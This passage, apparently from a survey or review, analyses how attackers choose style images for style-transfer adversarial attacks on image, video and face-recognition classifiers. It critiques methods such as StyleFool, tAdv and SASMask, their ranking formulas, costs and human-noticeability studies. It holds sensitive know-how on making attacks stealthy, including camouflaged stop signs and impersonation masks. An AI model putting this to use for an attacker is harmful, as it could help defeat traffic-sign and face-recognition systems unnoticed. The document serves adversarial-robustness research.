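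LPIPS also penalises successful restyling, because a new texture changes the network features it compares. Luo and colleagues use only these two scores, so their results measure how much the images differ from the originals, but not whether anyone would find them suspicious.

Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 such scores, including SSIM and LPIPS, with their participants' ratings of individual images. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a score orders the images as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For five of the six attacks, no score exceeded 0.27. For the sixth, SemAdv, a newer score called TOPIQ did best at 0.46 and SSIM did worst at 0.07. None of the scores tracked human ratings reliably across attacks. The study did not test style transfer, where the original image is an even less useful reference.

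Scores that compare whole sets of images did no better. Fazlija and colleagues combined several of these scores with TOPIQ into an overall ranking, which put NCF first even though people had found its images the most obviously edited. They also tried the vision-language model GPT-4o as a judge, at about $5 per attack instead of about £215 for a human study. Its ratings matched people's in marking most images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack as edited, but only 29% of AdvPP images received a negative rating. GPT-4o might serve as a first screen, though results could differ with a newer model.

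Another option is to train a score on human judgements of the kind of image in question. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduced a dataset of naturalness ratings for physical attacks, with records of where people looked, and an automatic score that agrees with those ratings better than earlier scores did. Such a score could in principle rate rust on a sign as natural. However, the score is itself a network, so an attacker who optimised against it might find images that score well but still look odd to people.

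### Has anyone varied the style image?

None of the human studies described here directly tested researchers' common claim that a well-chosen style image makes an attack harder to notice. A direct test would keep the photographs and the attack the same, change only the style image and ask people what they saw.

Duan and colleagues reported one percentage for all their style images combined. Bhattad and colleagues measured how often random and better-matched textures fooled the model, but they judged the look of these textures only by eye and did not ask workers to compare them.

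In *StyleFool*, Cao and colleagues came closest to a proper comparison of ways to choose the style image. They tested four, each on 50 randomly selected videos, and counted the queries each one needed, but they show the effect on appearance only in example frames from two videos. The participants in their study saw only results from the full method. In the *LocalStyleFool* ratings, both the style images and the restyled part of the picture changed, so the improvement could come from either.

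*CNCA* measured naturalness and attack strength while varying a threshold on the attack and keeping the description "yellow black graffiti" fixed. People rated the car's naturalness 4.79 out of 5 at the lowest threshold and 1.71 with no threshold. The attack was strongest at an intermediate setting, where the car scored 3.54, so loosening the threshold further made the car look less natural and the attack weaker. Nobody has published the same comparison for different style images. At SCOOTER's prices, comparing five ways of choosing the style image would cost a little over £1,000 in payments to participants.

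## The style selection problem

An attacker who has chosen a photograph, a model and a wrong label still has to decide which picture's texture to copy. People who restyle photographs for pleasure face a similar decision, and researchers have tried to automate it. *Arbitrary Style Transfer via Multi-Adaptation Network* (2020) listed a method for recommending style images as future work, and *Style Transfer Dataset* (2024) provides user ratings that could be used to train a program to rank styles for a given photograph. An attacker also needs the result to fool the model, which the best-looking one may not do.

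### A choice around an optimisation

The attacker starts with an original image *x*, a model *f*, a target label *t* (or none, if the attack is untargeted) and a candidate pool *P*. For each candidate *s* in the pool, an attack such as AdvCam produces a finished image:

$$x'(s) = \arg\min_{z} L(z;\, x, s, f, t)$$

Here *L* is the attack's total loss and *z* is any image the attack may produce. This is the inner problem. The outer problem is to find the candidate whose finished attack is least noticeable, provided that it works and preserves the content:

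$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in P} D(x'(s)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x'(s)) = t, \quad h(x'(s)) = h(x)$$

*D* is the share of people who notice or suspect the change, and *h* is the label that most people give, as before. In an untargeted attack, the first condition is only that the model's label differs from *h*. *D* is undefined until the attacker specifies which sense of stealth it measures. If no candidate in the pool meets both conditions, the attacker needs a larger pool or a stronger attack.

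Gong and colleagues also treat the choice of style as a nested optimisation, but they minimise the same loss at both levels. This is convenient because a computer can evaluate the loss but not *D*. But the loss is a poor substitute for asking people because its style term compares the finished image with the candidate style image. A sign that perfectly reproduces either purple marbling or rust therefore has a style loss of zero.

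The attacker cannot work out *x′*(*s*) by looking at *s*. Each of the attack's hundreds of steps depends on the one before, so no formula gives the result directly. The attack fails even if the target label comes a close second. The label a style favours can also be surprising. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution*, Zhou, Pei and Zhan (2022) found that copying zebra stripes onto an image could make a classifier label it "frog" with high probability, although the classifier's ten labels included "horse", which most people would have guessed. Zhou and colleagues compare picking style images at random to looking for a needle in a haystack.

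### Why the choice should matter

The argument uses the concept of a decision boundary, which separates images that a model labels one way from images that it labels another. At the boundary between "stop sign" and "barbershop", the two labels have equal probability. Each step of the argument leads to a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

| Step | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
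| The style loss pulls the image's features towards those of the style image. | In the target model, attacked images are no closer to their own style image than to others in the pool. |
| Some style images bring the original closer to the decision boundary than others do. | With the adversarial loss off, every candidate gives the target label the same probability. |
| Some style images look more like the original than others do. | People find the original equally natural in every candidate's style. |
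| Success therefore depends on the style image. | At the same strength and cost, attacks with every candidate succeed equally often. |
| Visibility therefore depends on it too. | Among attacks that succeed equally often, people suspect all of them equally. |

The first step is true almost by definition in the network that computes the style loss, but Cao and colleagues recognise that it may not hold in the target model. The next two steps are hard to doubt when the pool of style images is varied, since rust and fluorescent paint are unlikely to produce equally natural stop signs.

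The step to success is the weakest, because a strong attack can make up for a bad start by using more queries or changing the picture more. This seems to happen in practice. Bhattad and colleagues had a white-box success rate above 96% with each of three ways of picking the texture, and Cao and colleagues succeeded every time with each of four. When almost every attack succeeds, the difference between style images has to appear in the number of queries or the damage to the picture, so the claim about success should be limited to attacks of the same strength that use the same number of queries.

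Gong and colleagues provide some evidence for the argument. When they picked one style at random for their face masks, training stopped at different points and the strength of the attack varied greatly. Training a network also involves chance, so this supports the argument only if results vary more between styles than between repeated training runs with the same style.

No human study has yet tested the last step.

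### Why no single image is best

The best style image depends on the original image. *Automatic Content-Aware Color and Tone Stylization* (2015), which is not about attacks, sorted a large photo collection into groups by content, then ranked the available styles for each group by how often similar styles occurred there. A style that suits sunsets may rank low for portraits. The size of the style image also matters. *Style Transfer Dataset* includes the task of recommending a size for each style image, so the same picture at two sizes counts as two candidates.

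The best choice of style image can also depend on the target label. Shell texture is a sensible choice for "nautilus", but there is no obvious reason for it to push an image towards "traffic light". Gong and colleagues similarly argue that, in face impersonation, one fixed style is not always a good starting point for different people, so they choose a style for each target.

The closest evidence that the best style image depends on the target model is indirect. *NAT* (2025) trained several networks to generate perturbations, each by attacking a different neuron, and none was consistently the best across all target models. A texture's effect could plausibly vary across models in the same way, though *NAT* did not test style images.

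Finally, a pattern that looks ordinary in one place may stand out in another. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* notes that a vehicle painted to match its immediate surroundings would need repainting whenever it moved. The new background can also change the model's output.

A small stock of style images may still be good enough for most purposes. In a pilot study, Cao and colleagues suggested training one style-transfer network per style image in advance, then picking a network by colour. About 75% of a small batch of restyled videos fooled the classifier without any queries. But those attacks were untargeted, and a good enough style image is much easier to find for an untargeted attack than for a targeted one.

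### The cost of trying everything

The obvious solution is to run the attack with every candidate and show the successful results to people. For one photograph, target label, model and place, this costs

$$C = N \times K \times c + M \times u$$

where *N* is the number of candidates, *K* the number of strengths tried for each, *c* the cost of one run, *M* the number of candidates whose attack succeeds, and *u* the cost of testing one result on people.

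*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* measured 21.8 seconds per image for AdvCam. If each run takes that long, testing 1,000 candidate style images at ten strengths each would take 218,000 seconds, or about two and a half days, which is slow but feasible. The human tests are a bigger obstacle. If 100 candidates succeed and each needs a study at SCOOTER's price of about £215, the total cost is £21,500.

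For other designs, even the first part of the formula is impractically large. Gong and colleagues need about three hours to train their mask generator on one graphics card, so 1,000 separate training runs would take about 125 days. For a black-box attacker, *c* is measured in queries. The targeted attacks by Cao and colleagues took an average of 65,066 queries in one setting, or about 65 million for 1,000 candidates. At that average, their limit of 300,000 queries per attack would run out during the fifth candidate.

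Each new photograph, label or model requires repeating the whole computation. A practical method has to discard most candidate style images before the attack begins, or search the pool without completing an attack for each one.

### Three invented candidates

Suppose an attacker tries three style images on a stop sign. For each finished sign, the attacker measures how often it fools the model across many views and how many passers-by find it suspicious. The numbers in this example are invented.

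| Style image | Attack success rate | People who suspect something |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 60% | 10% |
| Graffiti | 90% | 25% |
| Purple marbling | 55% | 40% |

The attacker can discard marbling because rust fools the model more often and attracts less suspicion. Rust Pareto-dominates marbling, which means it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither rust nor graffiti dominates the other, because graffiti fools the model more often than rust but attracts more suspicion.

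To rank these two, the attacker must state a preference. One who needs a success rate of at least 80% will choose graffiti, and one who can accept at most 20% suspicion will choose rust. An attacker might instead want the highest chance of fooling the model without anyone noticing. If the events are independent and one person walks past, that chance is 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% for rust and 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% for graffiti. Rust becomes the better choice with three or more passers-by, and with ten the chance is about 21% for rust and 5% for graffiti.

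A single combined score also implies a trade-off between attack success and image similarity, even if nobody states it. Gong and colleagues add the success rate, as a fraction, to SSIM, which makes one percentage point of success worth 0.01 of SSIM. A styled mask with no attack in it would score 1.0 without ever fooling the model, while an attack with a 30% success rate and an SSIM of 0.65 would score 0.95. They use the sum only as a rough guide for setting their weights.

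The table is also incomplete, because it lists each style image at only one attack strength. Raising the strength usually increases both success and visibility, so each image has a curve of possible results. At a higher strength, rust might reach 90% success with 20% suspicion, and it would then dominate graffiti.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal among ordinary norm-bounded attacks. When every attack had the same cap on pixel changes, those that transferred best also looked worst. But when the researchers varied the cap from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks did better on almost every measure of image quality. They used several kinds of automatic score because they think no single one captures how noticeable a change is, but they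 report no human ratings for this comparison. A fair test of style images would also match success rates before comparing visibility.

### Choosing, mixing and making

So far the attacker has been choosing one existing picture from a pool. One advantage is that every candidate can be a photograph of something real, such as rust. But the candidates are discrete, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient from one to the next.

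Mixing removes that obstacle by giving each picture a weight. *Arbitrary Style Transfer via Multi-Adaptation Network* can merge several style images into one result. The number of options grows quickly, and ten pictures with weights in steps of 10% already allow 92,378 combinations. But a mixture of two ordinary surfaces can look unusual, as would a sign that was half snow and half rust-coloured sand. Gong and colleagues use weights only during the search and then keep the single style with the largest weight.

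An attacker can also make a new style image. *LogoStyleFool* (2023), an attack that adds a small restyled logo to a video, starts with a random image and changes it block by block to push the video classifier towards the target label. It places no limit on these changes because nobody will see the style image. The resulting texture is tailored to the model but may not resemble anything real.

Even attacks that generate their own style images may have to select from them, because they generate several. *LogoStyleFool* repeats the generation process from several random starts because the starting image affects the result, and *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) does the same to get more varied logos.

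### What a full solution must show

A method for choosing the style image automatically should meet six conditions:

- No person makes the choice, even indirectly. Cao and colleagues score their candidates automatically, but they allow an attacker who finds the target-class images unsatisfactory to download others using "common sense about the target class". That is a human choice.
- The researchers state what is in the pool. Cao and colleagues used a random 70% of two video collections, or about 9,300 and 4,800 videos. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) offers a model for smaller pools, with style images selected to cover a range of content, colourfulness and detail.
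- The method beats random choice from the same pool, with the same number of tries. If a random style image works 20% of the time, at least one of ten independent tries will work 89% of the time. A search that tries ten candidates therefore has to beat 89%. *On the Road to Online Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2022) included a random baseline when it tested nearest-neighbour selection for ordinary style transfer.
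- People label the finished images and judge how suspicious they look, with unaltered images for comparison.
- The attack works on models that played no part in the search, since the chosen style may suit one model's quirks. In one test, Gong and colleagues fooled the face recogniser they had trained against 98.8% of the time. On recognisers built on other networks, their average success rate ranged from 43.4% to 87.5%, depending on which network they had used for training.
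- The reported cost includes the search. Cao and colleagues do this by adding the queries they spend on selection to each attack's total.

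## Ranking candidate images before the attack

An attacker can score the candidate images first and restyle the original with only the best one. Computing the score must take little compute and require only the original, the candidate and perhaps one query to the model. The score must also predict some property of the finished attack, such as how many queries it will need or how odd the restyled image will look.

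### The nearest image of the target class

In their texture attack, tAdv, Bhattad and colleagues use a very simple ranking. Among photographs of the target class, they pick the one most similar to the original. The attack then minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{texture} + \beta L_{adv}$$

with the texture weight α at 250 and the adversarial weight β at 0.001 in most tests. There is no content loss.

The texture loss compares Gram matrices of an unusual kind. An ordinary Gram matrix pairs channels within one layer, whereas tAdv pairs each channel of a layer *m* with each channel of the next, deeper layer *n* that it uses:

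$$G^{m,n}_{ij} = \sum_p F^m_{ip}\, U(F^n)_{jp}$$

The deeper layer has a coarser grid, so the operation *U* enlarges it until its positions *p* line up with those of the shallower layer. Suppose a channel in the shallower layer has responses of 1 and 2 at two positions, and a channel in the deeper layer has a single response of 3 covering both. Enlarging the deeper grid repeats the 3, so the entry is 1×3 + 2×3 = 9. An entry is large when a fine pattern occurs inside a particular larger one, such as thin lines inside a spiral. Bhattad and colleagues found that this version gave more natural pictures and made the amount of texture easier to control.

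They also divide each squared difference by the spread of the attacked image's Gram entries, so the loss rises if the image's texture statistics become more uniform. They added this to stop the photographs from turning into artistic images.

The table compares three texture sources: any image in the collection, any image of the target class, and the target-class image closest to the original in a network's feature space. It gives the percentage of white-box attacks that produced the target label.

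| Texture source | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any image | 99.67 | 99.72 | 96.16 |
| Any image of the target class | 99.72 | 99.89 | 99.94 |
| Nearest image of the target class | 97.99 | 99.72 | 99.50 |

The attack success rates are too close to 100% to show that ranking helps to fool a model. On ResNet-50, attacks failed 2.01% of the time with the nearest image and 0.33% of the time with an arbitrary image, so ranking may have weakened the attack slightly. That arbitrary images succeed so often suggests that the adversarial loss can produce the target label with almost any texture, at least when the attacker has the model's gradients.

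The case for the nearest image therefore depends on how the results look. Bhattad and colleagues show the same pattern of artefacts in the lighthouse pictures described earlier and in a set where a merganser is classified as an "umbrella". Two examples are too few to show how often that pattern holds.

### Texture without the adversarial loss

Switching off the adversarial loss is a better test of the ranking. Bhattad and colleagues did this on ResNet-50 with the nearest target-class image. The table gives the success rate in percent for each combination of weights.

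| Adversarial weight | Texture weight 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00 | 99.61 | 98.55 | 95.92 |
| 0.0001 | 99.88 | 99.61 | 98.55 | 95.92 |
| 0.001 | 97.99 | 99.27 | 99.66 | 99.50 |
| 0.01 | 96.26 | 95.42 | 96.32 | 96.59 |

Texture alone produced the target label in a quarter of the attacks at a texture weight of 250, and in almost all of them at 500. If this result holds up, it is the strongest evidence that a well-chosen style can produce a particular wrong label by itself. The attack would also not need access to ResNet-50, because VGG-19 supplies all the features for the texture loss.

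In three of the four columns, the figures for adversarial weights of 0 and 0.0001 are identical to the second decimal. At a texture weight of 250, increasing the adversarial weight from 0 to 0.0001 raised success from 25.00% to 99.88%, so it would be odd if it made no difference at the other three texture weights. Someone may have copied part of one row into the other.

The other reason is that the attack transfers poorly. Images made against ResNet-50 with a texture weight of 1,000 and an adversarial weight of 0.001 made that network choose the target label in 95.92% of cases, but they fooled ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, only 19.12% of the time. If texture of that strength is enough to make ResNet-50 choose the target label, one would expect it to work much more often on such a similar network.

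The result at a texture weight of 250 fits the other evidence better. Attacks at that weight transferred between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 at rates of 20% to 35%, close to the 25% that texture achieved alone. The texture may transfer between models, while the adversarial changes may work only on the model that supplied the gradients.

Bhattad and colleagues report this ablation only for the nearest image. Running it with all three sources would show whether texture from the target class pushes a model towards the target label more than arbitrary texture does. That comparison would be more informative about ranking than the success rates with the adversarial loss on.

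### A score for colour

StyleFool, a video attack, ranks candidates with a formula. For an untargeted attack, the formula uses only colour, because Cao and colleagues reason that a style image with a similar palette will change the video less noticeably.

The method first uses the median cut algorithm to reduce each image to three typical colours, called colour themes. The algorithm starts with all the pixels in one group and finds which of red, green and blue varies most within the group. It sorts the pixels by that channel and splits them at the median. It repeats this on the resulting groups until there are three, and the median colour of each group becomes a theme.

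Cao and colleagues apply this only to the first frame of the video. Their classifiers take 16 frames at a time, usually less than a second of film, so the colours hardly change. They acknowledge that a longer video with several scenes might need several style images.

Distances between red, green and blue values do not match human perception well, so the method describes each theme by its hue *H*, saturation *S* and brightness *V*. It places the theme at a point in a cone:

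$$X = 50\,VS\cos H, \quad Y = 50\,VS\sin H, \quad Z = 86.6\,(1-V)$$

Black is at the tip, white is at the centre of the base, and the greys lie on the line between them. More saturated colours lie further from that line. The colour score is the sum of the nine straight-line distances between each theme of the video and each theme of the candidate, and the candidate with the lowest sum ranks first.

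In an invented example, a video of a skier in fog has three themes, which are greys with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One candidate image shows a grey sea, with greys of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The darkest grey in the video and the darkest in the sea are 86.6 × 0.1 = 8.7 apart, and the nine distances between the video's greys and the sea's add up to 191. The other candidate shows a blue sea, with fully saturated blues of the same brightnesses as the grey sea. Its middle blue is as bright as the video's middle grey but lies 50 × 0.5 = 25 from the line of greys, so the two are 25 apart. The nine distances for the blue sea add up to 314, so the grey sea ranks as the closer match.

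Because the formula compares every theme with every other, it favours candidates whose colours cluster around the middle of the video's palette, even over a candidate that matches the whole palette. A picture with exactly the same three greys as the skier video would score 208, worse than the grey sea, while a flat mid-grey picture would score 156, better than both. Pairing each theme with one counterpart would avoid this, because an exact match would then score zero.

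### Adding the classifier's confidence

For a targeted attack, Cao and colleagues choose among images of the target class and also ask the classifier about each one. They repeat the candidate image until it fills the 16 frames of a video, then submit this still "video" as a query. If the classifier's top label is the target, the candidate's confidence score is the probability of that label. Otherwise the score is zero, because the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. The attacker then chooses the style image *s* that minimises

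$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} d_{ij} + 10{,}000\,(1 - \text{confidence})$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between theme *i* of the video and theme *j* of the candidate.

If the target label in the example is "surfing" and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.90 for the grey sea and 0.95 for the blue one, the totals are as follows.

| | Grey sea | Blue sea |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distance | 191 | 314 |
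| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Confidence penalty | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 1,191 | 814 |

The blue sea now ranks first, although it is a much worse match for the foggy video. It would rank first with any confidence above about 0.912. No two points in the cone are more than 100 apart, so the colour distance can never exceed 900. That maximum affects the ranking only as much as a confidence difference of 0.09, so colour can decide only between candidates with nearly equal confidence.

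One weakness of the confidence score is that it measures the classifier's response to the whole picture. A classifier may label a still of a surfer "surfing" because of the board and the person on the wave, but style transfer largely discards the arrangement that makes them recognisable. Cao and colleagues expect the restyled video to move towards the target class if the style-transfer network and the classifier respond to similar features. They could test this more directly by generating a texture from the candidate's Gram matrices alone and submitting it to the classifier, which would also take one query.

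Ranking is much faster than restyling. Scoring an image takes about 0.42 seconds, and most of the scoring work is done only once for a whole series of attacks. Restyling one video takes 21 to 28 minutes. The UCF-101 pool has roughly 92 videos per class. With one candidate image from each, scoring a class would take about 40 seconds, while restyling a video with every candidate would take at least 32 hours. When Cao and colleagues attacked the C3D classifier on UCF-101, selection used about 300 queries, or 0.45% of the total.

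### What restyling adds to the attack

Cao and colleagues tested StyleFool on 100 videos each from the UCF-101 and HMDB-51 datasets, against the classifiers C3D and I3D. It succeeded every time within the limit of 300,000 queries. The average number of queries ranged from 23,556 to 65,066 for targeted attacks and from 1,526 to 6,643 for untargeted ones.

The most informative comparison is with an earlier attack that the StyleFool paper describes as StyleFool without the style transfer. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 videos, the earlier attack succeeded 62% of the time and used more than 209,847 queries on average, while StyleFool used 65,066. V-BAD, the best of the other attacks in that test, succeeded 85% of the time and used more than 117,053 queries on average.

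They also tried starting from videos that V-BAD had already altered to fool I3D. The targeted attack on C3D then took an average of 130,116 more queries to finish, twice as many as when it started from restyled videos. This supports their argument that matching feature distributions transfers between networks better than an ordinary perturbation does.

These comparisons favour StyleFool in one respect, because its targeted search has to end close to the restyled video, whereas the other attacks have to end close to the original. StyleFool has less distance to cover in its search because the restyled video resembles the starting video in colour and texture.

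In untargeted attacks on C3D, over half of the restyled UCF-101 videos fooled the classifier with no further search. Together with the other comparisons, this is good evidence that restyling helps. These tests don't show whether the ranking helps, because all of them used the top-ranked style image.

### Did the ranking save queries?

Cao and colleagues compared rules for choosing the style image on 25 videos from each collection, with C3D as the target. Every attack succeeded, so the table gives the average number of queries.

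| Rule | UCF-101, targeted | HMDB-51, targeted | UCF-101, untargeted | HMDB-51, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52,285 | 37,232 | 2,837 | 1,236 |
| Colour only | 77,642 | 49,227 | 2,228 | 937 |
| Confidence only | 55,534 | 43,575 | not tested | not tested |
| Colour and confidence | 44,096 | 31,894 | not tested | not tested |

In targeted attacks, the full formula needed 16% fewer queries than random choice on UCF-101 and 14% fewer on HMDB-51. Colour alone needed 48% and 32% more queries than random choice, and confidence alone needed 6% and 17% more. Cao and colleagues write that confidence alone reduces the number of queries, which is true compared with colour alone but not compared with random choice.

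They say colour did poorly because restyling a video in similar colours changes the classifier's output very little. The scoring formula may make this worse by favouring flat, middling images, which probably carry little texture typical of the target class.

It is harder to explain why the two criteria work together when neither works alone. The full method needed 21% fewer queries than confidence alone on UCF-101 and 27% fewer on HMDB-51, even though colour has almost no effect in the combined formula and the two methods should therefore choose much the same images. One possible reason is that the classifier gives many candidates a confidence close to 1. The full method would then choose between them by colour, whereas the confidence rule would choose by a meaningless difference in the third decimal place.

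The saving could also be due to chance. The full formula saved 8,189 queries per video on UCF-101, or about 205,000 over 25 videos. A single difficult video can use that many, as the worst case took 211,110 queries under the confidence rule and 257,676 under the colour rule.

The average number of queries also varies greatly between sets of videos. With the same classifier, the full method averaged 44,096 queries on these 25 UCF-101 videos and 65,066 on the 100 in the main experiment, a difference more than twice the apparent benefit of ranking. The comparison between the four rules would be more reliable than this suggests if they all ran on the same 25 videos. Cao and colleagues write that they selected 50 videos at random "in each scenario", which doesn't make clear whether every rule was tested on the same ones.

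Even a large random sample of images can give a misleading estimate of how well an attack works. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) repeatedly drew 1,000 photographs at random to test the same attack. Over 10,000 draws, the share of attacks that transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 ranged from 41.2% to 54.8%. Averages over 25 examples vary about six times as much as averages over 1,000.

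The full formula had a further advantage on UCF-101 because Cao and colleagues tuned its weight of 10,000, along with the attack's other weights, on 25 videos from that collection with the same classifier. They did not tune the weights on HMDB-51, so the similar saving there is some reassurance that the result does not depend only on tuning.

The untargeted results look better for ranking. Ranking by colour took 609 and 299 fewer queries than random choice, reductions of 21% and 24%. These reductions are again smaller than the differences between the ablation and the main experiment, where ranking by colour took 3,811 and 1,526 queries.

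### What "random" means here

Beating random choice means more when the random images all show the target class, since these are already well-informed choices, than when they come from the whole collection and could show anything. Cao and colleagues say only that they selected styles at random, without specifying the pool.

Judging by their algorithm, they drew style images for targeted attacks from the target class. The final search starts from the video that supplied the style image, and that video must already have the target label. An image of an unrelated action would usually give the search an unusable starting point. If this is right, the two criteria were compared with a strong baseline, which makes their poor results less surprising. It also means the experiment did not measure the benefit of using the target class.

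The same feature of the algorithm makes the targeted comparison hard to interpret. Changing the style image changes both the restyled video and where the search starts. A selection rule might therefore reduce the number of queries because the style is better or because the starting video happens to be convenient. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the starting video fixed and varying only the style image.

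### One style for each target label

Zhou and colleagues avoid this complication because their attack has no final search. They rank images by confidence, restyle the original and submit the result, without an adversarial loss or any queries to the target model. They use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

The attack is based on the idea that classifiers learn clusters of features that accompany an object but are not part of it. In one example, a classifier trained on many pictures of deer in forests labels a picture of an empty forest "deer". The attack uses style transfer to replace the corresponding features of the original image with such a cluster.

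Zhou and colleagues use two proxy models to find a style image. One has learned only from robust features, which still indicate the right label after a small perturbation, and the other only from non-robust features, which predict labels well but can be reversed by tiny changes. The best style image for a target class is the one whose style features both proxies assign to that class with high confidence. They use the chosen style for every image they attack, so the ranking depends on the target label but not on the image being attacked.

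The restyling matches the mean and standard deviation of each channel, as AdaIN does. It stops when the content loss leaves a set range or the style loss no longer falls.

On an ordinary ResNet-18, this produced the target label 64.62% of the time. The rate was 90.62% for "frog" and 90.24% for "truck" but only 45.92% for "automobile". Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attack works best when the style of the target class differs strongly from the others. Switching from ResNet-18 to GoogLeNet lowered the rate for "cat" from 56.90% to 8.94% but raised the rate for "automobile" from 45.92% to 76.07%. A ranking that works for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

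One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of the style image. They varied the weighting of the two proxies from 1:9 to 9:1, which sometimes changed the top-ranked image. On ResNet-18, a new style image lowered the success rate from 69.05% to 55.25% for "ship" and from 71.68% to 68.23% for "deer", but raised it from 66.45% to 79.64% for "truck". The choice between two highly ranked images could therefore change success by about 14 percentage points. For comparison, raising the weight on style from 10,000 to 80,000 increased success from 51.00% to 86.12% but also damaged the picture more.

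The main results give a rate of 90.24% for "truck", which matches neither of the two rates in this experiment, although all three are for the same model. Because the results for "ship" and "truck" moved in opposite directions, the experiment does not show which weighting an attacker should choose. Zhou and colleagues report no success rate for a random image of the target class, so it is unknown whether their ranking works better than choosing at random. They judge by eye that people can still recognise the pictures, which is difficult to confirm at 32 by 32 pixels.

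### Ranking regions as well as images

LocalStyleFool, an attack by Cao and colleagues, restyles only selected regions of a video. It also ranks the regions, and it gives each one the texture of a different part of another video.

The method divides the video's first frame into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects. It then estimates how much each region matters to the label with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to produce a heat map of influential areas. The attacker cannot access the target classifier's gradients, so the method uses those of a local ResNet-50 instead. Each region's score is a weighted sum of its importance on the heat map and its area. The method selects the highest-scoring regions until they cover a set share of the frame, then tracks them through the video.

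It ranks the regions of the style video in the same way, then gives each region of the original the texture of the style region with the same rank. The procedure doesn't check whether these pairs make sense, so if an archer's face and a lawn both ranked first, the face would get the texture of grass.

Cao and colleagues also dropped the colour score. For targeted attacks, they used the target-class video with the highest confidence, and for untargeted attacks, a random video from any class but the original. Despite this simpler choice, LocalStyleFool needed about as many queries as StyleFool. Its average was lower in seven of twelve comparisons, including four of the six untargeted ones. On UCF-101 with C3D, for example, LocalStyleFool averaged 70,425 queries for targeted attacks and 3,575 for untargeted ones, compared with 73,104 and 3,676 for StyleFool.

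The untargeted results cast doubt on whether ranking by colour saves a fifth to a quarter of the queries, as the earlier ablation suggested. If it did, a method that chooses at random, as LocalStyleFool does, should fall behind. But the comparison is indirect, because LocalStyleFool also changes which parts of the video it restyles.

Restyling alone succeeded in over 8% of the targeted attacks and 53% of the untargeted ones. The highest untargeted success rate was 81.3%, for the R3D classifier on videos from Kinetics-700, a larger, higher-resolution collection. However, R3D correctly labels only 63.1% of that collection's test videos, so the 81.3% is impressive only if the attacked videos excluded those it already mislabeled.

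Cao and colleagues also tested the ranking of regions on 50 UCF-101 videos. Choosing regions by area alone required over 12% more queries on average, because large regions often missed the part of the picture that mattered. Choosing by the heat map alone sometimes selected regions so small that the attack became difficult or failed. Cao and colleagues did not test different style videos while keeping the regions the same.

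### Pools that resemble the training data

All of these rankings have had favourable pools, because the candidate images came from the same dataset that the target model was built for. Bhattad and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on ImageNet, using target-class images from ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for the style images, the proxies and the target models. Cao and colleagues took the pool and the videos under attack from the same collection, and attacked a classifier for that collection.

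In StyleFool, this conflicts with the assumption that the attacker has no access to the training set. Unless Cao and colleagues kept the pool separate from the training videos, the classifier had probably been trained on many of the candidates. It would tend to label those correctly and with high confidence, so they would rank high. An attacker collecting surfing videos from the internet may find fewer that the classifier recognises as surfing, especially when it is shown a single repeated frame.

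If the classifier gives no candidate the target label, every confidence score is zero and the formula adds the same 10,000 to each total. The candidates are then ranked by colour alone, which was the worst of the four rules in the targeted ablation.

The nearest-image rule should be less fragile, because it needs photographs of the target class but not the target model's output for them. The candidate images may also come from a different collection than the photographs being attacked. Bhattad and colleagues used textures from ImageNet to attack a network that captions MSCOCO photographs. They show captions in which the attack changed a chosen word to "dog" or "bird", but they give no success rate, so the examples show only that a pool from another collection can work.

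For an untargeted attack, the candidate images may not have to resemble the training data. Luo and colleagues used ten artworks that shared no subject or category with the photographs they attacked. They report success rates of 99% on ResNet-50, their surrogate model, and 95% on other models. Their adversarial loss accounts for some of this success. They describe their choice of style as "data-driven", but their algorithm takes the style image as a fixed input, and they do not compare the artworks with each other.

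Cao and colleagues could have measured the effect of the pool with the data they had, by attacking a UCF-101 classifier with HMDB-51 style images of actions that appear in both datasets. If UCF-101 images gave a larger saving than HMDB-51 images, the difference would show how much the ranking depends on drawing the pool from the classifier's own dataset. Some members of the group later stopped using the pool in *LogoStyleFool*.

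## Optimising the style during the attack

An attacker who ranks style images chooses one before the attack begins and cannot change it if the attack goes badly. Several attacks instead adjust the style as they run, using the same gradients or queries as the rest of the attack. The most direct example is SASMask (stealthy adversarial style mask), Gong and colleagues' method for making their printed face masks. It chooses from a set of candidate style images while training the network that produces the mask.

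A face-recognition system converts each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and matches two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. SASMask's generator takes a plain mask pattern and a style image and produces a styled mask. Software uses a 3D model to fit this mask onto photographs of faces, then applies noise, rotations and shifts in viewpoint. The face-recognition loss falls as the masked face's embedding approaches that of the target, the person the wearer wants to impersonate.

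### Turning a choice into a mixture

Gradients cannot guide a choice among *K* separate pictures, so Gong and colleagues replace it with a mixture of all the candidates:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k S_k, \qquad h_k = \frac{\exp(w_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j/\tau)}$$

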